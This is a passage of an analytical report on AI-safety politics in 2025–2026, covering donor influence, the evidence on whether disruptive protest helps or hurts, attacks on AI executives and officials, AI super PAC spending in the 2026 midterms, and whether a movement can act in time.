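Anthropic, which sells frontier AI, is the largest known donor to a campaign for rules on it. When the company announced its first $20 million in February 2026, it argued that good rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Its critics think it is trying to shape the rules in its own favour. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had already accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would hurt smaller competitors. Leading the Future similarly argues that regulation protects established companies, although its own donors also have large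 stakes in AI.

The accusation about smaller competitors is weak when applied to laws like New York's, whose revenue threshold exempts nearly every start-up. Anthropic may still gain some advantage, because it already publishes safety policies and so has less to change than a rival that doesn't.

A more serious worry is that the campaign will leave out measures Anthropic would oppose. According to HR NEWS, Public First wants transparency from frontier developers, limits on exports of advanced chips and freedom for states to make their own laws. Anthropic could accept all of that, and the chip limits would mostly hurt its Chinese rivals. It would find it harder to accept a licensing authority that could refuse to let it train its next model. Public First's directors might avoid demanding one without being told to, because they know Anthropic gave half the money.

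HR NEWS, citing The Intercept, also reports that Anthropic gave on condition that its money not go towards elections. This condition has less effect than it seems to, because the nonprofit can spend Anthropic's $40 million on staff, lobbying and issue advertisements and save its other $40 million for elections. The gift even helps the nonprofit comply with the tax rule, because the more it spends on other things, the more it is allowed to spend on elections.

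Other groups refuse industry money. The Future of Life Institute takes no donations from Big Tech or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and the institute says he has no role in its decisions. It still has a connection to the industry through Jaan Tallinn, a donor who has a say in its decisions as a board member and was an early investor in Anthropic.

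Guardrails Alliance has a milder version of the same problem. Some of its donors work at AI companies, whose employees often own shares in them, so a rule that cut the value of those companies would cost some donors money. Their donations may be more convincing because they fund a campaign against the donors' own financial interest.

### Does sponsorship spoil the message?

Leicht's objection to astroturfing rests on how politicians interpret protests. He argues that a legislator values an anti-AI group of 5,000 voters as a sign of what many quieter voters think, more than for its own votes. If a safety funder recruited and coached those 5,000 people, the group is much weaker evidence of what other voters think.

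Suppose a legislator receives 1,000 letters about AI. If people wrote them unprompted, she might guess that each writer stands for 50 voters who share that view, or 50,000 in total. If she learns that a sponsor contacted everyone in the district who was likely to agree and got 1,000 of them to write, she may conclude that only those 1,000 hold the view. Leicht fears that she will then discount unprompted letters too, because she can't tell them from sponsored ones. He says senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where safety money comes from and dismiss advice they can link to the main funders.

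People who want a movement reply that a vote counts the same whoever organised it. Leicht rejects this as too simple, and he is right that a few thousand votes won't decide most legislators' elections. The reply is stronger in a close race, or when organisers can show that people will vote on the issue. Labour history also supports it, since union organisers have usually been paid and employers have long blamed strikes on outside agitators.

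Constituents' calls can evidently sway legislators' votes even when a campaign organises them. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole worked with a campaign in Michigan that arranged for constituents to telephone some state legislators, chosen at random, about a bill against bullying. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), they estimated that the calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. The experiment didn't test what would have happened if an opponent had exposed a controversial sponsor, which is Leicht's worry.

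Messages that take little effort to send get less respect. About half of the congressional staff surveyed by the Congressional Management Foundation in 2005 believed that groups sent identical form messages without the constituents' knowledge. That suspicion has some basis, since New York's attorney general found in 2021 that a campaign paid for by broadband companies had generated more than 8.5 million fake comments to a federal regulator, many of them using real people's names without permission.

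AI will make this worse. In a study published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 7,000 state legislators emails written by students and by a language model. Legislators answered the model's emails almost as often as the students'. If their offices come to assume that AI might have written any email they receive, tools like ControlAI's will lose much of their value, and a visit from six constituents will be worth more by comparison.

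Sponsors can therefore do less damage by paying for organisers, rooms and training than by paying for messages. But even small payments to volunteers can look bad. PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month in 2026, and an opponent could call them paid protesters. The French branch's membership fees are harder to attack, because its members are paying to take part.

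## Do disruptive protest and violence help or harm the cause?

Opponents can discredit a movement by exposing who pays for it, or by pointing to the worst thing anyone has done in its name. Since 2025, people angry about AI have marched, fasted and blocked doors, and a few have turned to violence. Researchers who study protest movements for other causes mostly find that the public turns against groups that disrupt or destroy things. They disagree about whether such tactics help or hurt more moderate groups working on the same issue.

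### What protesters have done

Most AI protests have been small and legal, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. According to Transformer, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US explained the low turnout by saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

In 2025 a handful of activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. They aimed their protests at AI companies, whereas climate hunger strikers have usually tried to pressure governments. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He had been to a brief PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He thought pressuring a company meant "coming every day" and "actually being annoying".

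Trazzi later organised Stop the AI Race, the march in San Francisco in March 2026. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

Stop AI, a Bay Area group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested some of them.

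### Threats and attacks

Transformer and jasmi.news described the incidents below within days, before any court had tested the allegations.

| Date | Incident | Early reports about those involved |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat | The alleged author was said to be a senior member of Stop AI |
| Early April 2026 | Someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a local councilman in Indiana | A note on the doorstep read "NO DATA CENTERS" |
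| 10 April 2026 | Someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home | Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk |
| Within two days | Someone shot at Altman's home | Police arrested two people, then released them pending investigation |

Nobody was hurt in either attack on Altman's home. The motive is clearest in the case of Gibson, who had recently approved a data centre. The firebombing suspect had written that AI executives were gambling with the lives of his readers' children, and police reportedly found a document in his bag that named other executives. Fear of extinction is a plausible motive, though Jasmine Sun, who quotes his writing on jasmi.news, says she doesn't know exactly what drove him. The two people arrested over the later shooting reportedly had no connection to the firebombing suspect.

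His known tie to PauseAI was 34 messages, posted over a couple of years on its public chat server. Neither account describes an organisation planning or paying for an attack. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" the firebombing and all violence, intimidation and harassment. PauseAI and Stop AI had already condemned violence after the November threat.

Many people outside the field reacted differently. Users on Instagram and Reddit joked about the firebombing, and one asked how to support the suspect's bail fund. Transformer compares this to the sympathy for Luigi Mangione, the man charged with killing a health insurance executive in 2024. Nobody knows how many people feel this way, because the people who post such comments are not a representative sample of the public.

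### Contrast or guilt by association

Extremists can make moderates look reasonable by comparison. A senator who would never meet Stop AI may feel safe meeting a group that wants audits. Extremists can also discredit moderates, if people judge the whole movement by its worst members. The sociologist Herbert Haines named both effects "radical flank effects" in 1984, after finding that white donors gave more to moderate black organisations in the 1960s as radical ones became prominent.

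Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. They asked 1,116 Americans to read about two invented animal rights groups, one after the other. The second group always demonstrated peacefully. The first group was also peaceful in some versions, but in others it blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat lorries. Support for the second group averaged 5.01 out of 7 when the first group was peaceful and 5.25 when it was radical.

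The experiment was repeated with 1,656 people and two climate groups. Support for the moderates was 73.2 out of 100 when the radicals damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars, compared with 69.3 when they did not. The differences in both experiments are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Violent and disruptive tactics had a much larger effect on support for the radicals themselves, which fell from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal rights experiment.

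The radicals' tactics affected support for the moderates, but whether the radicals wanted kinder farms or an end to eating animals made no significant difference. If the same is true of AI, a legal march for a pause won't make an audit law look more moderate or make the law's supporters look like extremists.

The experiments' design favoured contrast, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. People read about the two groups within minutes, and nobody tried to link the groups. A real voter might hear about a blockade in March and a safety bill in June, and remember only that both concerned AI.

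Two of the same researchers had already studied how radical tactics affect support for a movement. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. In all six, people supported a movement less when its members used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property, and in five they also became less supportive of its central cause. The dilemma is that these same tactics can attract attention and pressure institutions.

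A group that blocked roads over AI might therefore win a little support for a milder group while losing support for the rule both groups want. This isn't certain, because the 2022 experiments found no loss of support for the wider cause. A hunger strike may carry less of this risk. Feinberg and colleagues define extreme protest as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, and a man who fasts outside an office mainly harms himself.

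### What happened on the motorway

In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week climbing the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab had the polling firm YouGov survey 1,741 adults just before the protests and 1,415 of the same people just after. The share who supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%.

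A United Nations climate summit in the same fortnight could have caused the rise, so the researchers checked whether people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth. They did, but only by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for about a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. If anything, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil became slightly less supportive of climate policies, though the difference could be chance.

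The Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive climate protest, presents the change in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) as 2.02 million more Britons supporting Friends of the Earth. That figure includes everyone who changed their mind that fortnight for any reason.

A much larger French experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit for moderates. Its 8,001 participants were shown either no protest or one of four, ranging from a peaceful march to damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group and for measures such as a carbon tax. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which people disliked the activists but showed no sign of turning against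 the wider movement.

Studies may disagree partly because they cover different audiences and periods. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets. Short bursts of coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, coincided with more support for the moderate Fridays for Future in articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, but less support in comments at right-leaning outlets. Neither pattern held over longer periods. The researchers suggest that laboratory experiments capture people's initial annoyance, which may fade as they get used to the protests.

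People who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, and Simpson and colleagues found no difference between Republicans and Democrats. Still, an AI movement that needs votes from both parties should take the German result seriously.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI protests. Social Change Lab's British trial in 2026 compared the harms campaigners might talk about but did not compare tactics. Evidence from climate protests may not transfer well, because most people had opinions about climate change long before protesters blocked the M25, while few have any opinion of AI safety groups.

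### When protests turn violent

The best evidence on violence comes from the American civil rights era. Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, Wasow compared wet and dry places, because rain keeps people off the streets but is otherwise unlikely to affect how a county votes months later. He estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

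Violence did attract attention. PRI (2020) reports that *The New York Times* gave almost three times as much coverage to a protest when both police and protesters were violent. But Wasow found that newspapers and politicians talked more about keeping order when protesters started the violence, and more about civil rights when police or vigilantes attacked peaceful protesters. An attack on a chief executive's home could likewise start a debate about protecting executives, which would not help pass a law on testing models.

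Nonviolent disruption can sometimes attract more useful attention. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, and the public disliked it. Social Change Lab credits the campaign with making insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups win policy changes, but Insulate Britain itself declared that its direct action had failed.

The political scientist Ryan Enos warns in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying Wasow's findings to the present, because racial politics has changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones. An attack by one man with a firebomb resembles the 1960s riots even less. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken five months after the attacks on Altman's home, most Americans still thought AI companies had done too little to prevent serious harm. Support for rules evidently didn't collapse, though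 it might have been higher without the attacks.

### Why 3.5% is the wrong target

Activists often claim that a nonviolent movement wins once 3.5% of the population takes part. The climate group Extinction Rebellion adopted the figure as a target. In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people.

The number comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019) explains that Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. A huge crowd may bring down a ruler by persuading soldiers and officials to stop obeying orders. But an AI law needs a majority in the legislature and then years of enforcement, and a crowd can't work out technical details such as what an auditor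 should test.

Success is also harder to define for AI policy than for the removal of a dictator, since people can reasonably disagree about whether SB 53 was a victory. PBS (2023) made the same objection to applying the 3.5 per cent figure to environmental protest. According to Commons Library, Chenoweth calls the figure a "rule of thumb", warns that it may not apply to other kinds of reform, and notes that most successful movements never reached it. About 200,000 people, roughly a third of one per cent of the population, wrote to their MPs in support of Britain's Climate Change Act.

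### Can AI safety groups keep their distance?

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public sees the moderates as clearly distinct and can't link them to the radicals. He thinks this is very unlikely for AI safety, because the movement and the policy organisations would probably share funders and few outsiders know the field well enough to tell its members apart. He recalls how much the field suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and effective altruist donor later convicted of fraud.

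Leicht's condition is reasonable but largely untested. The moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments gained support without disowning the radicals, though participants read about the two groups as separate organisations. The researchers suggest that opponents could weaken or even reverse the effect by convincing the public that the groups were one, but they didn't test this.

AI safety, however, looks badly placed. When Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for half a century, and half of British adults already supported its goals. Few voters could explain how Stop AI, PauseAI and Stop the AI Race differ. People from different groups also appear at the same events. A former hunger striker organised the San Francisco march, where Elmore of PauseAI and Soares of MIRI both spoke. An opponent with Leading the Future's budget could link them in a thirty-second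 advertisement.

Organisations can partly distance themselves from violent rhetoric by acting quickly. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to run its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. He is still a prominent campaigner, so the centre protected its own reputation more than the movement's.

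But even if nobody had tried to build a movement, and PauseAI had never existed, opponents could have blamed experts for the April 2026 firebombing, because the suspect wrote about existential risk, an idea that researchers had spread through books and essays. A teachers' union is less exposed to such blame because people already know it for something else. This supports Leicht's preference for groups with their own identities, but also supports bringing such groups into a coalition. A wider coalition would still have to answer for more people it can't control, including anyone who shoots at a councilman's house over a data centre.

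### Does organising give anger a lawful outlet?

Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a more structured outlet than violence, and that the safety community's silence leaves room for attacks. Its main evidence is that the climate movement has warned of catastrophe for decades without provoking the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

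One comparison is weak evidence, and the two causes differ in important ways. Climate change has thousands of contributors and unfolds over decades, while people who fear superintelligence often blame a few named executives and expect disaster within years. The firebombing suspect also had an outlet of sorts in PauseAI's chat server. Opponents of the Indiana data centre had one in a public planning meeting, where the audience booed Gibson's promise of 300 jobs.

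These cases don't refute the argument either. Posting in an online chat is very different from organising in Hahrie Han's sense, where the person who trained a newcomer would probably notice if he began to talk about violence. If a movement talked ten people out of an attack, researchers would have no incidents to count. Attacks are also so rare that even a large study might not detect whether organising had reduced them.

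Sun doesn't blame safety advocates or critical journalists for the attacks, but she thinks people should expect the more inflammatory rhetoric to lead to violence. A movement that recruits by warning of extinction would give more people a lawful way to act. It would also persuade more people that there is an emergency, and some of them may decide that lawful politics is too slow.

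## What did the 2026 American elections show?

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave people who were angry about AI a lawful way to act on that anger. They also gave AI investors and AI safety donors their first chance to see how much their money could influence a general election. Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The main AI super PACs all claimed some success, including the one whose biggest spending went to a candidate who lost.

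### What the groups spent

Published spending totals range from $72.3 million to about $110 million, mainly because they count different things. The lower total, which Gage takes from Transformer's campaign finance tracker, covers independent expenditures up to 6 November. An independent expenditure is money spent for or against a federal candidate without coordinating with a campaign, and groups must report it to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). According to the tracker, groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

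The higher total comes from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The report gives more than $63 million for Public First, a figure from the group itself, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. These add up to at least $117 million, so even the higher published total is slightly low.

Bloomberg's figures may include money that a federal tracker misses. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Groups don't report spending on state races to the FEC as independent expenditures. Public First gave $3 million to another committee that supported Scott Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A tracker may count that money under that committee instead. Spending by the networks' nonprofits may account for more of the gap.

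The tracker's figure for the light-regulation side also looks too low. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, says Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries alone. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group then spent about $10 million on the general election. The article also cites another tracker, run by the researcher Molly White, which gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That total is probably closer to what AI super PACs spent on federal candidates.

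Guardrails Alliance had much less money, with nearly $400,000 in hand in its July filing, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that the group later spent over $1 million against each of two candidates and another $300,000 supporting an opponent of one of them.

### Who would have won anyway?

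| Group | Spending | Result | Main weakness of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million, according to Bloomberg | 41 of 48 candidates won | Many held safe seats |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won | Results mostly followed party |
| Guardrails Alliance | At least $2.3 million on two House races | All 5 general-election targets lost | 4 were Republicans |
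| Tomorrow Together | Part of the tracker's $44.4 million | All 6 targets lost | All were Republicans |

Leading the Future's win rate of 85% was provisional, because news organisations had not yet called two of its races. It is also a poor measure of the group's influence. All three candidates the group supported in competitive general election races lost: Darline Graham, a senator from South Carolina, and the House candidates Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina.

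Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, shows how easily a group can achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who are already expected to win. Its spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

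Public First won a smaller share of its races than Leading the Future, but the comparison is unfair because Public First put less effort into safe seats. The Democrats it supported in the general election won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. Most of the Republicans it supported lost, though Pete Ricketts kept his Senate seat in Nebraska.

Gage gives the two populist groups a combined record of 11 for 11. But both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so together they had only ten targets, nine of them Republicans.

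### How much was the Democratic wave?

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The popular vote swing was the largest in a single election cycle since the aftermath of Watergate, according to L.A. Times' *California Democrats crush GOP opponents in first test of new district maps* (2026). Some analysts attributed the California results to anger over tariffs, petrol prices and immigration raids.

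A group that opposed nine vulnerable Republicans in such a year could expect to do well. If each had an 80% chance of losing and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. A national swing affects every race at once, so the chance of all nine losing was higher than that, even if neither group had spent anything. The swing could also explain Leading the Future's losses, since all three of its competitive candidates were Republicans.

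One House race in Florida helps separate the effect of party from that of AI money. Leading the Future, the industry group, had supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, with over $300,000 during the primaries, while Public First, the safety group, supported his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, as one would expect if most voters were choosing a party. This is only one race, but the result fits the general pattern better than it fits any theory about AI.

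Graham's defeat is harder to dismiss. Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her campaign. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline". But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) notes that the money came in the final weeks, when the seat already looked in danger. South Carolina also wasn't the only upset, since Democrats won Senate seats in Texas, Kansas and Iowa, according to The Nation's *After the Celebration, Some Key Lessons From Election 2026* (2026).

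Democratic campaigns evidently thought that opposing technology companies and data centres would help them. They aired advertisements against one or the other in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a Semafor analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy official who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, doubts that it did help. The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) reports his point that Democratic candidates for governor who didn't support data centre bans performed better than those who did. That comparison means little unless it allows for how Democratic each state already was.

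The Cato Institute cites an October poll in which less than 1% of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. It also notes that in several key states, voters who told exit pollsters AI was a crucial or major factor were more likely to vote Democratic. AI may have changed some votes in many places, but nobody has shown that it decided any seat.

### Two Democrats who lost to Democrats

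Alex Bores in June and Jimmy Gomez in November both lost to other Democrats, so a swing between parties can't explain their defeats.

Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The totals again vary, as Sledge (below) counted $21.3 million from the two networks in FEC records, while Fortune (2026) put the AI companies' spending at $27 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 39.1% to 35%, with 85% of the vote counted.

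Leading the Future could claim to have helped defeat a man who wrote a law it disliked, but the result hardly shows that voters rejected the law, because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. Lasher also had the support of Governor Hochul, the retiring congressman and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. HR NEWS reports that a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. With that much help, he might have won even if neither AI network had been involved.

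Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as the AI industry's enemy, but the margin of about four points isn't enough to tell whether they did. The race is good evidence that spending more doesn't guarantee a win, since Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one and still lost. In his victory speech, Lasher told both companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

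Gomez, a congressman from Los Angeles, lost a safe Democratic seat to another Democrat. California sends the top two primary candidates to the general election regardless of party, and in this district both were Democrats. Guardrails Alliance opposed Gomez and supported Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. She had pledged to refuse super PAC money, but a super PAC can spend on a candidate's behalf without her consent.

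AI was a minor part of that contest. Gomez led Gonzales-Torres by 46% to 30.7% in the June primary, according to the New York Post's *Democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres unseats Jimmy Gomez in LA House race*. In August the House Ethics Committee announced an inquiry into allegations of sexual misconduct by Gomez. He denies wrongdoing, but the L.A. Times' *Allegations against Rep. Jimmy Gomez fuel momentum for DSA-backed challenger Gonzales-Torres* (2026) said the allegations left him vulnerable to her challenge. By September, a poll reported by Wu (2026) in *California Dem faces election turbulence* had the two statistically tied.

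Gonzales-Torres won by about 59% to 41%. The candidates also disagreed about Israel, and Truthout's *AIPAC-Funded House Dem Loses to DSA-Backed Challenger in California* reports that Gomez had received $2.6 million from the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. Gonzales-Torres said on election night that Los Angeles doesn't belong to "Big AI", but she put AIPAC and crypto ahead of it. Guardrails Alliance may have widened her lead, but it can't reasonably count the result as proof that voters punish politicians over AI.

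### How a super PAC is supposed to frighten politicians

Leading the Future copied a theory of deterrence from Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favour regulations the industry opposes, and giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties. The theory is that other politicians will then avoid making an enemy of the industry, even if it spends nothing on them.

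The crypto industry spent at least $133 million on federal races in 2024, according to The Intercept (2024). When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year, Fairshake said he was leaving "thanks to our efforts". Fairshake's advertisements typically don't mention cryptocurrency, according to Citation Needed, the site that hosts White's tracker. Voters therefore don't have to agree with the industry to be persuaded by them. AI groups used the same approach in the Illinois primaries in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that their advertisements and the crypto industry's were mostly about fighting Trump and only occasionally alluded to their industries.

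Suppose a senator thinks that voting for an AI safety bill gives her a one in ten chance of facing a big advertising campaign, and that such a campaign would give her a one in five chance of losing her seat. Voting for the bill then carries a 2% risk of defeat. If few of her constituents care about the bill, that may be enough to change her mind. But if public anger means that voting against it carries a 3% risk, because her opponent will call her a friend of AI billionaires, the threat fails even though the industry has as much money as before.

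Sledge found that the networks put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. According to HR NEWS, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31% of it in competitive races, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Critics of the industry told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future said instead that money does more in primaries, where it can make an unfamiliar candidate known. It made an exception for Graham, who was the main reason it had spent anything on competitive races by then.

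Campaign spending in safe seats can buy access to politicians even when it can't change who wins. Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the AI industry may want "a few friends in Congress" who can stop regulation.

### Did the threat work?

Fairshake's threat looks weaker than it did in 2024. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White calculates that about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

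Leading the Future doesn't seem to have deterred candidates from talking about AI. Sledge noticed general-election candidates competing to look more favourable to safety and regulation. Donalds, on whom the network had spent more than $2 million, came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Sam Altman, whose company's president helped fund the network, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

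Those are public statements, however, and a politician who gives in to a threat has good reason to keep quiet about it. She may leave an audit requirement out of a draft. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News in September that the spending would "pay off once the new Congress takes office", but nobody can test that prediction yet. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and plans to keep spending through 2028.

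Supporters of regulation are trying their own form of deterrence. Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI industry money so politically damaging that candidates avoid it, and says it will oppose candidates the industry supports. Its perfect record could help even if it didn't cause the defeats, because deterrence depends on what politicians believe. But experienced campaign staff can recognize a wave election and may discount that record. Candidates also can't refuse independent expenditures, only denounce them, and they have no reason to do so if the group will oppose them anyway.

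Public First has a different problem, which is to reassure legislators that they can support AI rules without losing their seats. It could not prevent Bores's defeat, but Wiener and Rutinel will both be in Congress, so writing a state AI law evidently doesn't end a political career.

### Is AI becoming a Democratic issue?

Public First supported candidates in both parties so that AI safety would not become a partisan cause. After the November elections, it has several new Democratic allies but few new Republican ones. If Republicans conclude that AI safety is a Democratic cause, a bill could pass the House and then fail in the Senate or be vetoed by Trump.

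The Republicans who survived the wave mostly hold safe seats, where they have more to fear from a primary challenger or an angry president than from a Democrat. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, so it may now, perhaps by accident, have more allies than Public First among the Republicans whose votes a bill would need.

By July, the industry-funded network Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, according to Citation Needed. Republicans who wanted AI rules had little reason to fear the network's attacks, though the White House had already killed a Republican's bill in Utah without them.

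The parties may also not divide so neatly. Donalds is a Republican, and so is Celeste Maloy, a Utah congresswoman supported by Public First who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's talk of beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Brad Carson, who runs Public First with a former Republican congressman, expects candidates in both parties to criticize technology by 2028.

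Republicans who think AI cost them votes have a reason to move towards regulation, but those who blame their defeat on tariffs and petrol prices don't. The evidence that AI decided any seat is weak, which makes the second explanation easier to defend. Democrats could make it easier still by using the issue of AI mainly to attack Trump's donors, because a Republican who then voted for an audit law would seem to be admitting that the attack was fair.

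### What the winners have promised

Most newly elected members can't introduce a bill until the new Congress meets in January 2027, so there is little legislation to judge them by. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said the House majority must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, whom Public First helped win her primary, made more specific promises to regulate chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards for generative AI.

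House progressives had already introduced a resolution on 29 October against bailing out AI companies if the AI boom collapses. It would reassure voters who resent the industry's wealth but wouldn't affect how companies train or test models. Among sitting members, Lori Trahan has gone furthest towards rules for frontier AI. Her November outline proposes a federal law that would leave stronger state laws in place.

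Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, responded to the winners by pointing out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. But a committee majority can investigate and issue subpoenas without 60 votes or the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Hearings could force companies to explain their safety practices under oath, and could provide evidence for a later bill, like the evidence Sadler's committee collected from millworkers.

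## Can a movement act fast enough, know enough and reach across borders?

Even a well-funded and well-organised movement could be too slow to keep up with AI. Hearings that begin in 2027 might produce a law a year or two later, and AI companies may have trained several new generations of models by then. The movement's supporters could also know too little to judge technical rules, and a national law might only push development into another country.

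### Is there time?

Friends of the Earth took three years to win a climate law, and the ten-hour campaigners took 17 to win theirs. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. If he is right, a three-year campaign that starts now will probably finish too late. Money would then be better spent on advisers who already have access to officials and companies than on organisers.

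Other forecasters expect a longer wait, though they define the system differently. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system at October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming that such a system arrives this century. Under its demanding definition, the AI would have to beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also thinks its experts have been underestimating progress. Some scholars reject the idea of a countdown altogether. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, describes the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, whose pace societies can still control.

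Deciding whether a movement is worth building doesn't require settling this dispute. Even Clark's estimate leaves a 40% chance that his milestone comes after 2028, and a campaign could still matter in that case. A movement can also block a bad law much faster than it can pass a good one. In 2025, opponents of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws defeated it about six weeks after the House passed it. Experts aren't obviously quicker, since they have been asking Congress for a frontier safety law for more than three years.

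### How a disaster shortens a campaign

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Oil spills are one of the main cases in Thomas Birkland's study of such events, *After Disaster* (1997). Congress had argued about liability for spills since the 1970s. It passed a law 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989.

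Passing the law took more than the spill. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that policy changes when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics come together, which they rarely do for long. Social Change Lab similarly says in Waging Nonviolence that trigger events mostly amplify movements that already exist.

### The incidents of 2026

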